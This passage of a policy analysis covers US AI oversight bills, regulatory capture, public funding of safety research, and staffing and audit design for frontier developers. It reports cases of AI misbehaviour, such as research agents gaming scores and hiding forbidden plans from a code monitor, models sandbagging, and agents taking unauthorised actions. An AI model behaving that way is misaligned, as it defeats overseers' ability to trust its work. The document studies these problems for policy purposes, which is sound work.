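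One advantage of an industry-funded body after *Slaughter* is that the president does not appoint its staff and cannot dismiss them directly. He can still pressure them through the regulator that supervises the body. Such a body would depend less on the White House, but it would depend on the developers that fund it.

### One order, from evidence to court

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives real help in making a pathogen, and an outside team gets past the safeguards in an afternoon. Here is how the case would proceed under S.5616 and under a committee that used CFIUS's current procedure.

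Under S.5616, the developer sends the Under Secretary its results and written notice that it wants to release the model. The Under Secretary has 90 days to review the results, with help from the health and nuclear agencies, and five more days to announce a decision. The bill does not expressly require the developer to wait for that decision, so the Under Secretary would have to add that requirement by regulation.

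She can only forbid the release, explain why and offer technical advice; she cannot order a particular repair. Because the developer wants permission, it strengthens its filters and asks for another review, which again takes up to 95 days. If she still refuses, the developer can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to decide. A developer that went through both reviews and the appeal could wait 280 days, plus the time it took to prepare its requests.

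If the developer released the model anyway, the attorney general could ask a federal court to enforce the ban. The developer would face fines of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly broke the ban could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could also challenge the ban in court. The bill has no special rule for such a case, so the ordinary law on agency decisions would apply. A judge would ask whether the Under Secretary had followed the statute and given a reasoned explanation based on the evidence, which is the kind of review under which MetLife won its case.

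A committee modelled on CFIUS would start with an intelligence assessment and put two agencies in charge of the case, perhaps Commerce and Health. It would have 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation. Meanwhile, it could negotiate an agreement that required the developer to keep a biological filter running, pay an outside monitor and report every failure. The agreement would be a corrective order, and the committee could fine the company for breaking it. If the developer refused to agree, the committee could impose conditions itself or ask the president to block the release. The president would have 15 days to decide, so the whole process could take up to 105 days, or 120 with an extension.

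The two routes take about the same time to reach a first ban, but a developer that suspected a political motive would have a much better chance of proving it in court under S.5616. Under the CFIUS law, judges can review the procedure for blocking a deal but not the president's reasons. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it.

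Both procedures are too slow for a model that is already causing harm. An overseer would also need an emergency power, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act.

### The case for one accountable body

When several agencies are involved, each may see only part of a problem. A developer with a serious incident might deal with a state emergency office, the NSA, CAISI, Michael's reporting system and the FTC. If three companies had the same fault and nobody noticed, no official would clearly be to blame. A single body that received every report could compare them, and Congress would know whom to question.

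There is a case for sharing some of the work, however, because the relevant expertise is spread across agencies. Only a few government scientists are allowed to see the classified nuclear data needed to judge whether a model's weapons advice is correct. The people best able to assess a cyberattack may work at the NSA, and those best able to assess a pathogen may work at health agencies. A new agency could not quickly build all of this expertise itself. Borrowing staff, as in S.5616, would let one official make the decision with the specialists' help, provided that other agencies lend people they would prefer to keep.

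### Objections

Existing law deals fairly well with a company that lies to customers, but it gives no agency a general power to make a developer repair a faulty monitor before anyone is harmed. Opponents of a new overseer say existing law is enough because fraud, hacking and dangerous exports are already illegal. Clayton expects other mechanisms to develop through dialogue, as they have with the SEC and the Federal Reserve. This comparison weakens his case, because a bank that ignores the Federal Reserve's advice knows that an order may follow.

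Capture is a more serious worry. A regulator of five or six companies will hire from them, learn from them and lose staff to them. Paul Christiano, for example, led safety work at the government's AI institute between his two roles at OpenAI. His criticism of the industry suggests that these moves have not made him lenient towards it, but they show how small the labour market is. A committee of many agencies may be harder for one industry to capture. But some of those agencies are also the industry's customers. The Pentagon buys AI from the companies that send incident reports to Michael's system, so it has a reason to keep them running.

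Requiring the overseer's staff to wait a fixed period before joining a developer would help, and so would publishing the overseer's decisions. But neither would have prevented the delay at Davis-Besse, where officials wanted to spare the owner a cost. Congress could address that problem more directly by requiring the overseer to publish its staff's safety recommendation whenever its leaders reject it.

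The strongest objection to giving an overseer power over releases is that approval could become political. A president could hold up a critic's model or approve a friend's, and after *Slaughter* no commissioner could safely refuse to help. The steel case shows that this can happen under presidents of either party. Congress could limit the damage by listing the risks that justify a ban, requiring written reasons and allowing prompt review by a judge. S.5616 does the first two, and would also require its office to tell Congress each year how many models it had reviewed and the results. Refusing to create an overseer would not remove the danger, because a president could still punish a company through export controls or government contracts.

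Agencies are likely to dispute jurisdiction whatever form the oversight body takes. The Justice Department has set up its own Super Intelligence task force to coordinate cases and work with the White House's task force. Prosecutors should notify the department's task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This should stop two offices from pursuing the same company on conflicting theories, but it also gives political appointees an early chance to discourage a case. A statute that names one lead agency and sets a deadline for the others to object would settle many disputes without giving anyone a veto.

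A permanent office takes time to set up. If a senator reintroduced S.5616 and it became law in April 2027, Commerce would have until October to open the office and until April 2028 to finish the test, the scoring rules and the regulations. The first 90-day review could then run until July 2028. An interagency commission could start within weeks, using staff its member agencies already employ. Congress might sensibly use one to coordinate reports and emergencies while the permanent office hires.

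## Public funding of safety research

An overseer can only require developers to use safety methods that exist. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter in which AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Developers already pay for research on better techniques. The argument for adding public money is that developers fund too little of this research and have reasons to avoid some kinds.

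### Why a developer buys too little

A hypothetical method for catching models that sabotage their own tests would cost $30 million to develop. It would be worth $20 million to each of five developers and $100 million to everyone else, for a total of $200 million. No developer would pay for it alone, because it would spend $30 million to gain $20 million. All five would gain if they split the cost at $6 million each, but each would gain more if the other four paid.

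Economists call this kind of knowledge a public good because one developer's use of the method does not limit anyone else's, and after publication it is hard to stop companies that did not pay from using it. A developer could keep the method secret, but then four other companies would keep training models without it, even though copying it would cost almost nothing.

A simple model illustrates how large the shortfall could be. Suppose that spending *x* on research produces a total benefit of *B*√*x*, so that doubling the benefit takes four times the money. The benefit minus the cost, *B*√*x* − *x*, is highest at *x* = *B*²/4, which is the best amount for society. A developer that captures only a share *s* of the benefit maximises *sB*√*x* − *x* and spends *s*²*B*²/4. In the example, its share is 10% ($20 million of $200 million), so it would spend 1% of the best amount for society. The square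 root is an assumption, and the shortfall would be smaller if returns to research diminished faster.

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated that commercial research by American companies from 1981 to 2001 returned at least twice as much to society as to the companies themselves. The gap is probably wider for safety research, since much of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product.

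### What companies fund anyway, and what they avoid

Developers have a commercial reason to fix chatbots that ignore instructions or obey commands hidden in a web page, because these faults make the product worse. Public funding for this work may only save developers money they would have spent anyway.

Developers have much less reason to pay for a better audit method, which would mostly find problems in their own systems. They also have much less reason to fund a test that ranks rival companies' safeguards, or an experiment that might show a popular safety technique failing on larger models. Developers may also neglect designs that are easier to supervise but harder to sell. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on one called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to have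 as little agency as possible. Companies that sell agents are unlikely to prioritize this design.

OpenAI accepted part of this argument in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to independent alignment research. It said outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

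Medical research illustrates the risk of relying on companies to investigate problems with their own products. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies and found that those paid for by manufacturers were about 27% more likely to report favourable results. Some of the difference may not be due to bias, because companies prefer to test products that they expect to work.

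A public funder would get more for its money by starting with research whose likely results a developer would prefer not to see published. AI companies sometimes publish results that embarrass them. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

### Five ways to spend the money

Grants are best for collecting ideas from people no developer would think to hire. The AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project fund in July 2025 and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after expert review. One funded group of economists is studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems in check. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method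 whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which might make a model's behaviour easier to predict.

The 60 projects share £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. AISI promised another round for the summer of 2026, but now writes in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year. It still expects to offer other academic grants. Such gaps are a weakness of grants, because a university cannot easily keep a research group together between rounds. AISI also makes smaller awards of up to £200,000, including those from a £5 million fund that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in March 2025 in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

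A government laboratory can keep specialists together for years and let them work with unreleased models and classified information. It can also build tools that are too routine for an academic paper, such as software that checks whether a test environment is offline. However, its priorities follow the government's. In October 2026 Britain put £100 million into a new AI laboratory for biosecurity, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, which is valuable but won't show whether a model is deceiving its developer.

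A funder that offers a prize pays only if someone succeeds. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross a stretch of desert, and no entrant got further than about seven miles. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course. A prize for understanding a model's inner workings would be harder to judge than a race, because there is no agreed test of whether researchers have succeeded. If the prize were based on a published benchmark, entrants might also train for it, so the organisers would need to keep a second test secret.

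Access to computing power and models can be worth more to an academic than cash. The Alignment Project launched with up to £5 million in cloud credits, DIGIT reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to the British biosecurity laboratory. Credits cost a company less than their face value if it has spare capacity. They usually give access to a finished model, but not to its weights or training records, and a laboratory that relies on them could lose them if it annoys the donor.

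A levy on developers deals directly with free-riding. In the invented example, a law that charged all five companies $6 million would pay for the method, and none could leave the bill to the others. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI collect fees from large frontier developers and from IVOs, according to Lori Trahan's office. If AI revenue were $200 billion a year (also an invented figure), a research levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million. Companies that pay a levy will want a say in how the money is spent, so the law would have to bar them from helping to choose projects.

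### What governments spend

National budgets are hard to compare because governments announce multiyear sums, mix testing with research, and count private contributions differently. These are the main programmes aimed at AI safety or security:

| Programme | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Test frontier models and study their risks |
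| Alignment Project | £27 million for its first 60 grants | Alignment research in many disciplines |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, UK | £59 million over several years, from 2024 | Mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do |
| CAISI, US | About $10 million a year | Test models and write voluntary standards |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US | $20 million, from 2023 | University research on systems with provable or measurable safety |
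| European Commission's AI Office | A tender of about €9 million in 2025 | Methods for assessing general-purpose models |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | Government and university research on AI risks |

The annual figures for AISI and CAISI come from an opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*. It also reports that AISI received £240 million in 2025, which presumably covers several years. The Treasury did not give a period for the extra £120 million either. The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

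ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, funds researchers who want to write a mathematical description of the part of the world an AI system acts on, state what must not happen there, and have software prove that the system's actions keep the risk below a set level. This could work for a power grid, but it is much harder to see how anyone would write such a description for a general-purpose agent on the internet.

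In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the academic research in computing, and it ran its safety programme with money from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the government has pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in science, but that its overall research funding is due to fall in 2027. Officials often announce uses of AI in science, such as drug discovery, together with safety research, although they are separate kinds of work.

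CAISI could grow if Congress supports it. A House committee advanced a bill in June to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only sets the amount Congress may spend, so CAISI would still need an appropriation to get the money.

The research title of the Great American AI Act draft would mainly set up testbeds where national laboratories and companies evaluate AI systems together, create federal prize competitions, and give permanent legal status to the National AI Research Resource, which provides researchers with computing power and data. Little of this is specific to safety. The prize topics include interpretability and cybersecurity, but also chip design, border security and modernising old government software. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)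 explains that members of Congress had already proposed the prizes and the research resource in separate bills. Either could therefore pass without the draft's contested rules on preemption.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Adding up the whole table, as if governments would spend every multiyear sum this year, gives the highest plausible figure for public funding, roughly $440 million at about $1.34 to the pound. That is six cents for every $100 of the companies' investment. It overstates public funding because companies and donors supplied part of the Alignment Project's money.

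The comparison is still crude. Most of the $725 billion is for data centres and chips, many of which will run shopping sites, advertising and other companies' software. Safety research also doesn't have to grow in step with data centres, because inventing a method costs the same however many of them use it. It would be better to compare public funding with what the developers spend on safety, but they do not publish consistent figures. The joint pledge by Anthropic and Accenture of at least $1 billion each for new safeguards is by itself larger than the public total.

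### Whether public money replaces private money

If the government pays for a monitor that OpenAI would have built anyway, OpenAI can move its engineers to another product and the public gains nothing. Economists call this crowding out. Nobody has measured it for AI safety, but there is good evidence from other fields.

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million of public funding for medical research led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. The US National Institutes of Health funds applications through separate institutes, whose budgets run out at different scores, so one proposal can be funded while an equally good one is not. This let the researchers separate the effect of the money from the promise of the topic.

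*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, a 2019 working paper by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, used changes in defence spending to estimate how public research funding affects private research spending, because these changes often have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects. A 10% rise in government-funded research in an industry led companies to raise their own research spending by about 4%.

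Direct payments to companies have a more mixed record. Scott Wallsten (2000) studied an American grant programme for small businesses and found that the grants replaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell compared companies that narrowly won an Energy Department grant from the same programme with others that narrowly lost. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, while the larger follow-up grants had little effect. Unlike OpenAI, the companies that received the early grants could not easily raise money elsewhere.

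For AI safety, this evidence favours open research by outsiders over subsidies for the developers' own teams. Private money could also displace public money, since a finance ministry might contribute less if developers are already giving. OpenAI, for example, supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects AISI selects.

### People or computing power

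Safety research budgets went mostly to salaries until recently, but an August 2026 study raises the possibility that much of the money should now go to computing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to correct, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to hidden instructions. Anthropic has an interest in a good result, because two of the three authors are affiliated with it (the third is with UC Berkeley) and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8.

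For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data, and a separate monitor read their code to enforce this.

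The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes on each benchmark:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 0.45 of its 0.60 gap, or 75%. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three benchmarks using a geometric mean, the cube root of their product. Results of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, so an agent could not do well by neglecting one benchmark. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero.

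Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The most striking result was on deception, where the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at about 20%.

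The contest was also uneven, because the researchers submitted each idea once and never saw a result, while the agents' winning idea was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The score was a geometric mean, so neglecting one benchmark was enough to give a human idea zero, and its inventor had no chance to fix it. Chen and colleagues recognise this and treat the result as a case for dividing the work between researchers and agents. More surprisingly, agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in 30 runs that did not.

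An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Assuming the chip costs another $4 an hour, an average Alignment Project grant of about $600,000 would fund either two years of a researcher's time or 75,000 agent-hours, enough for more than 300 runs of the kind Chen and colleagues carried out.

The difficulty would be finding 300 faults worth giving to the agents. They need several good benchmarks for each fault, because training against only one did not produce methods that generalised. Noticing a new fault and working out how to measure it is still largely a job for people. The agents also rely heavily on earlier research. On flattery, 98% of their methods used versions of one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each condition only once.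 A government that paid only for computing would be using up existing ideas that public grants helped to create.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a deeper reason to keep paying human researchers. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe. They argue that automated work on these tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI is attempting sabotage. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not safe. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper.

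The study doesn't contradict this, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that a benchmark could measure. Even with these faults, their monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer or copied a benchmark's format. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

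In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to correct the ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The evidence that a weaker model can do nearly as well is limited, because Sonnet 5 chose its best method using the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65% figure, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training.

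A sensible budget would pay for computing where good benchmarks exist, and for people to build new benchmarks, look for unknown faults and check the agents' work. Benchmarks deserve particular attention from public funders because all developers can use them but have little to gain from paying for one that makes their own model look bad.

### Objections to public funding

Outside researchers often cannot get access to frontier models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model even from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The British government replied that AISI still works closely with Anthropic. Researchers can do a lot without frontier models. Most of the agents' work in the August study used freely available models that fit on a single chip. But small models may be unable to hide their reasoning or recognise a test, so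 they are poorly suited to research on those behaviours. Governments could make model access a condition of any help they give developers, or require it by law for vetted researchers.

Another objection is that the field is short of good researchers, not money. Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in a UK government press release, though he helps run a body that would receive more funding. The Alignment Project's figures partly support his claim. It turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, which would have cost about £18 million to fund at the average grant. Some may have been rejected because they were weak, but the best of them were probably nearly as good as the weakest of the 60 that were funded.

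Extra money can also push up pay instead of producing more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages substantially, and concluded that the usual estimates of its benefits could be 30% to 50% too high. Safety funders can reduce this effect by recruiting mathematicians and economists instead of bidding for people already in the field. Fellowships take longer but increase the supply of researchers.

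Safety research can also make AI more powerful. Training models on human feedback began partly as a safety technique, and it helped turn language models into products that millions of people use. Anthropic has published the software behind the August study, and someone could give the same system a hacking benchmark or reward it for making a model more deceptive. No funder can rule this out, but some topics carry less risk than others. Better methods for finding a model's hidden goals mostly help the people checking it, while cheaper training methods help everyone who builds models. Funders could ask applicants which of these their work more closely resembles, and hold back the few results that would mainly help attackers.

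Grant panels tend to prefer familiar ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned medical research proposals to expert reviewers, who gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Automated researchers do not obviously solve this problem, since they followed the published literature closely. Chen and colleagues could make them more original by rejecting unoriginal proposals, but in later audits the new methods did better on one fault and worse on another. A public funder can tolerate such uneven results more easily than a company can. It could reserve part of its budget for proposals on which reviewers strongly disagree, or choose by lottery among those that pass a basic quality check.

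## Staff, cost and how the instruments depend on one another

Research grants take years to produce new specialists. Until then, testers, auditors, investigators and government overseers have to recruit from a small group of people, many of whom work for the developers. Paul Christiano, for example, moved from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to OpenAI's safety committee. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team of evaluators.

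### What each instrument needs from the others

| Instrument | What it needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| External red teaming | Sound methods, and threats worth testing for | Researchers; companies that report incidents |
| Internal audit | A standard to check against | The public overseer |
| Incident investigation | Complete logs that nobody has altered | Internal auditors who checked the logging beforehand |
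| Public overseer | Reliable findings to act on | Testers, auditors and investigators |
| Safety research | Real failures to study, and models to study them on | Investigators and developers |

The Hugging Face inquiry lacked some evidence because resets had erased part of the record of the agents' activity. An internal auditor who had checked in June whether those records survived a reset could have had the problem fixed before July. An overseer could then have required other developers to keep the same records. Without one, each company decides for itself whether to learn from the inquiry's report.

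Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has suggested a similar division of work. Independent auditors would report to company boards, and officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This arrangement would work only if the government employed people who could tell a good audit from a bad one.

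### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year government loan. It also reports that the UK's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

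Assuming each employee costs $300,000 a year with benefits and overheads, $15 million would pay for 50 people. The true number is probably lower, since CAISI also has to buy computing power.

CAISI has had trouble keeping its leaders too. The administration removed a new director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, is now also its acting director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. A White House official said this would bring them closer to decisions on AI. The move might also bring CAISI more money, but critics fear that officials could soften its findings to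 please the industry.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders can't easily judge its work. Transformer found that developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. This is weak evidence that CAISI's testing is poor, because CAISI may have reported flaws privately.

A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the body will eventually need closer to $100 million. On the same assumption about costs, $20 million would pay for about 67 people and $100 million for about 333. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agrees that CAISI could use more money but told Congress that the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies, FedScoop reports.

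### How many specialists the checks would need

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues published the best-known staffing estimate in 2024, in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and medical software, and concluded that a public body auditing advanced AI in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen people gathering evidence on a single threat. They scaled other regulators' staffing to an American AI industry worth $25 billion, a figure that is now badly out of date. They call their own estimate simplistic, because a larger industry doesn't necessarily need more audits.

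Counting the work directly avoids this problem, but it requires other guesses. The estimate below assumes five frontier developers, each releasing two major models a year, and 45 working weeks per person. Apart from the dozen testers per threat and the embedded teams of six, the figures are invented.

| Task | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Three threats per model, 12 people for six weeks on each | 48 |
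| Embedded evaluators | Six people at each developer | 30 |
| Internal audit | Ten people at each developer | 50 |
| Yearly outside audit | Ten people for four months at each developer | 17 |
| Investigations | Six a year, with five people for six months on each | 15 |
| Public overseer | Standards, incident reports and rechecks | 50 |

The total is 210 people. Stein and colleagues find that governance and security audits resemble work that auditors already do elsewhere, so about a third of the staff could come from existing professions. The other 140 or so need to understand frontier models.

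METR had about 35 employees in September, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, so the checks would need four times as many people. Some of them already work at METR and at organisations such as Apollo Research and Irregular. But they also do research and work for clients abroad, so not all of their time would be available for checks under a new law.

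Recruiting staff is a bigger problem than raising money. METR reports $71 million in new commitments, enough to pay 35 people for four years at $503,000 each, the highest salary it advertises. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was short of talent, not funds. She explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that METR has to compete directly with developers for staff because it needs people who follow the latest safety research. METR also refuses donations from developers' employees, according to its *Why donate?*, which protects its independence but rules out many of the potential donors who best understand its work.

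If all 210 people earned METR's top salary, their pay would total about $106 million a year, roughly half of what the 0.1% levy in the earlier invented example would raise.

AI could do some of the work, but it does not yet seem able to design the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to propose new evaluations and its staff considered none of the proposals useful. The result comes from METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models do better at tasks where a computer can check the answer, so they could run established tests and search logs while people decide what to look for.

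### Six people inside a company of thousands

After Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. His firm sells AI security services, but the concern is reasonable.

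In 2012, when traders at JPMorgan Chase's London office lost about $6 billion, two regulators had roughly 105 examiners at the bank, or one for every 2,500 employees. Relative to staff, a team of six at a developer with 5,000 employees (an assumed figure) would be about three times as large, with one member for every 830 employees. The bank's examiners also had legal powers and decades of experience with similar banks, yet they did not stop the trades. Reportedly, none of them was stationed in the unit responsible.

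What evaluators spend their time on matters as much as how many of them there are. Six people could thoroughly check one important claim, such as that monitoring covered every training run, but they could not vouch for the whole company. A report implying that they had would be misleading.

### When all the checks fail together

Several imperfect checks can be much better than one, as long as they fail for different reasons. Suppose that red teaming, internal audit and an outside audit each miss 30% of serious problems. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same problem is

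0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that in 20% of cases all three rely on the same faulty company records and miss the problem together. In the other 80% they work independently, as before. The chance that they all miss a problem becomes

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.027) ≈ 0.222, or about 22%.

The 30% applies only when the records are sound. If it were each check's overall failure rate, the joint figure would still be about 20%.

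The obvious remedies hardly help. Most of the improvement comes from giving a check its own evidence:

| Arrangement | Serious problems that every check misses |
|---|---|
| Three checks that share records | 22.2% |
| Add a fourth check that uses the same records | 20.6% |
| Halve each check's own failure rate to 15% | 20.3% |
| Give one of the three its own source of evidence | 8.2% |
| Give two of the three their own separate sources | 4.0% |

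An auditor could compare a developer's list of training runs with its cloud provider's bills. An investigator could get logs from the system that an agent attacked, and a red team can test the model itself instead of reading about it. One faulty database would then no longer make every check unreliable. The sources are still not completely independent, since a company could give the red team the wrong version of a model.

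The checks can also all miss the same problem even when their records are accurate. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester, an auditor and a regulator who all used this method would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. The same could happen if they all used one AI model to read the logs and that model tended to rate bad behaviour as acceptable.

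Collecting evidence separately takes more staff time than sharing it, so sharing is tempting when specialists are scarce. A reasonable compromise is for teams to share routine work, such as converting logs into a common format, while each team draws its own sample and gets at least one important record from outside the company.

### Reporting first or audits first

Lawmakers could begin with incident reporting and investigation, or with compulsory audits. The staff likely to be available in 2027 could handle the first option. Developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, a rate of about 90 a year. If a reporting law covering near misses raised this to 900, and each report took a specialist two days to assess, eight people could handle them. Six full investigations would take another 15 people, for a total of 23.

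Yearly outside audits would need 17 people in the estimate above, so they are not obviously harder to staff. The bigger problem is the lack of a standard. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law clause by clause and concluded that its audits depend on assessors and measurement methods that do not yet exist. If Congress required audits immediately, auditors could confirm little more than that each company had followed its own policy. Incident reports would help fill this gap by showing which controls fail in practice.

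Defining a reportable incident can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that the government still had no settled definition four years later. Congress could save time by writing the definition into the AI law itself, perhaps starting from California's list.

The best argument for starting with audits is that reporting begins only after something has gone wrong, and the first serious accident might be a catastrophe. Reports also depend on the developer noticing the incident, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip.

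A narrow early audit would address much of the second problem. Auditors would check only whether a developer's logs are complete and whether somebody responds to its monitors' alerts. Three people could spend ten weeks at each of five developers, which is little more than three full-time jobs. Reporting, investigation and this small audit could therefore all start in 2027, and full audits could follow once investigators had some results. Voluntary testing for the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, should continue in the meantime.

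If Congress also overrides state laws, it could keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins, which would avoid the gap in protection that Khan warns about.

### Testing deadlines when the tester is short of staff

OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. Khan objects that this would make the testing requirement weakest when CAISI was most overloaded.

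Models could go on sale untested even if CAISI had enough staff on average. Suppose it has two teams, each test takes one team six weeks, and the deadline is eight weeks. Working 45 weeks a year, the teams could complete 15 tests, more than enough for ten models. But if four developers submit models in the same week, CAISI will finish two tests in week six and the other two in week 12, so two models could go on sale untested. Developers often release models close together because none wants to fall behind. A developer that feared a bad result could also deliberately submit its model at a busy time.

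A four-week extension would have been enough in this case, and Khan also suggests a time-limited extension. Congress could combine an extension with spare capacity, for example a third team that does research when there is no queue. An agency that must justify its budget every year will find idle testers hard to defend, so the law would need to assign that team research from the start.

### The cost to smaller developers

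Compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's revenue. Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million, including staff time. That is 0.01% of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. A company that barely qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, with $50 million in revenue over three years, would pay about 30% of its yearly revenue. However, it would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time, so the audit would add only about 1.5% to its spending.

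The burden is heaviest for a new company about to enter that tier, and Khan compares the audit and testing requirements to a tollbooth at that point. The company may also struggle to find an auditor at any price, because its larger rivals can book the few qualified teams years ahead. A levy based on revenue would solve the cost problem but not the shortage of auditors.

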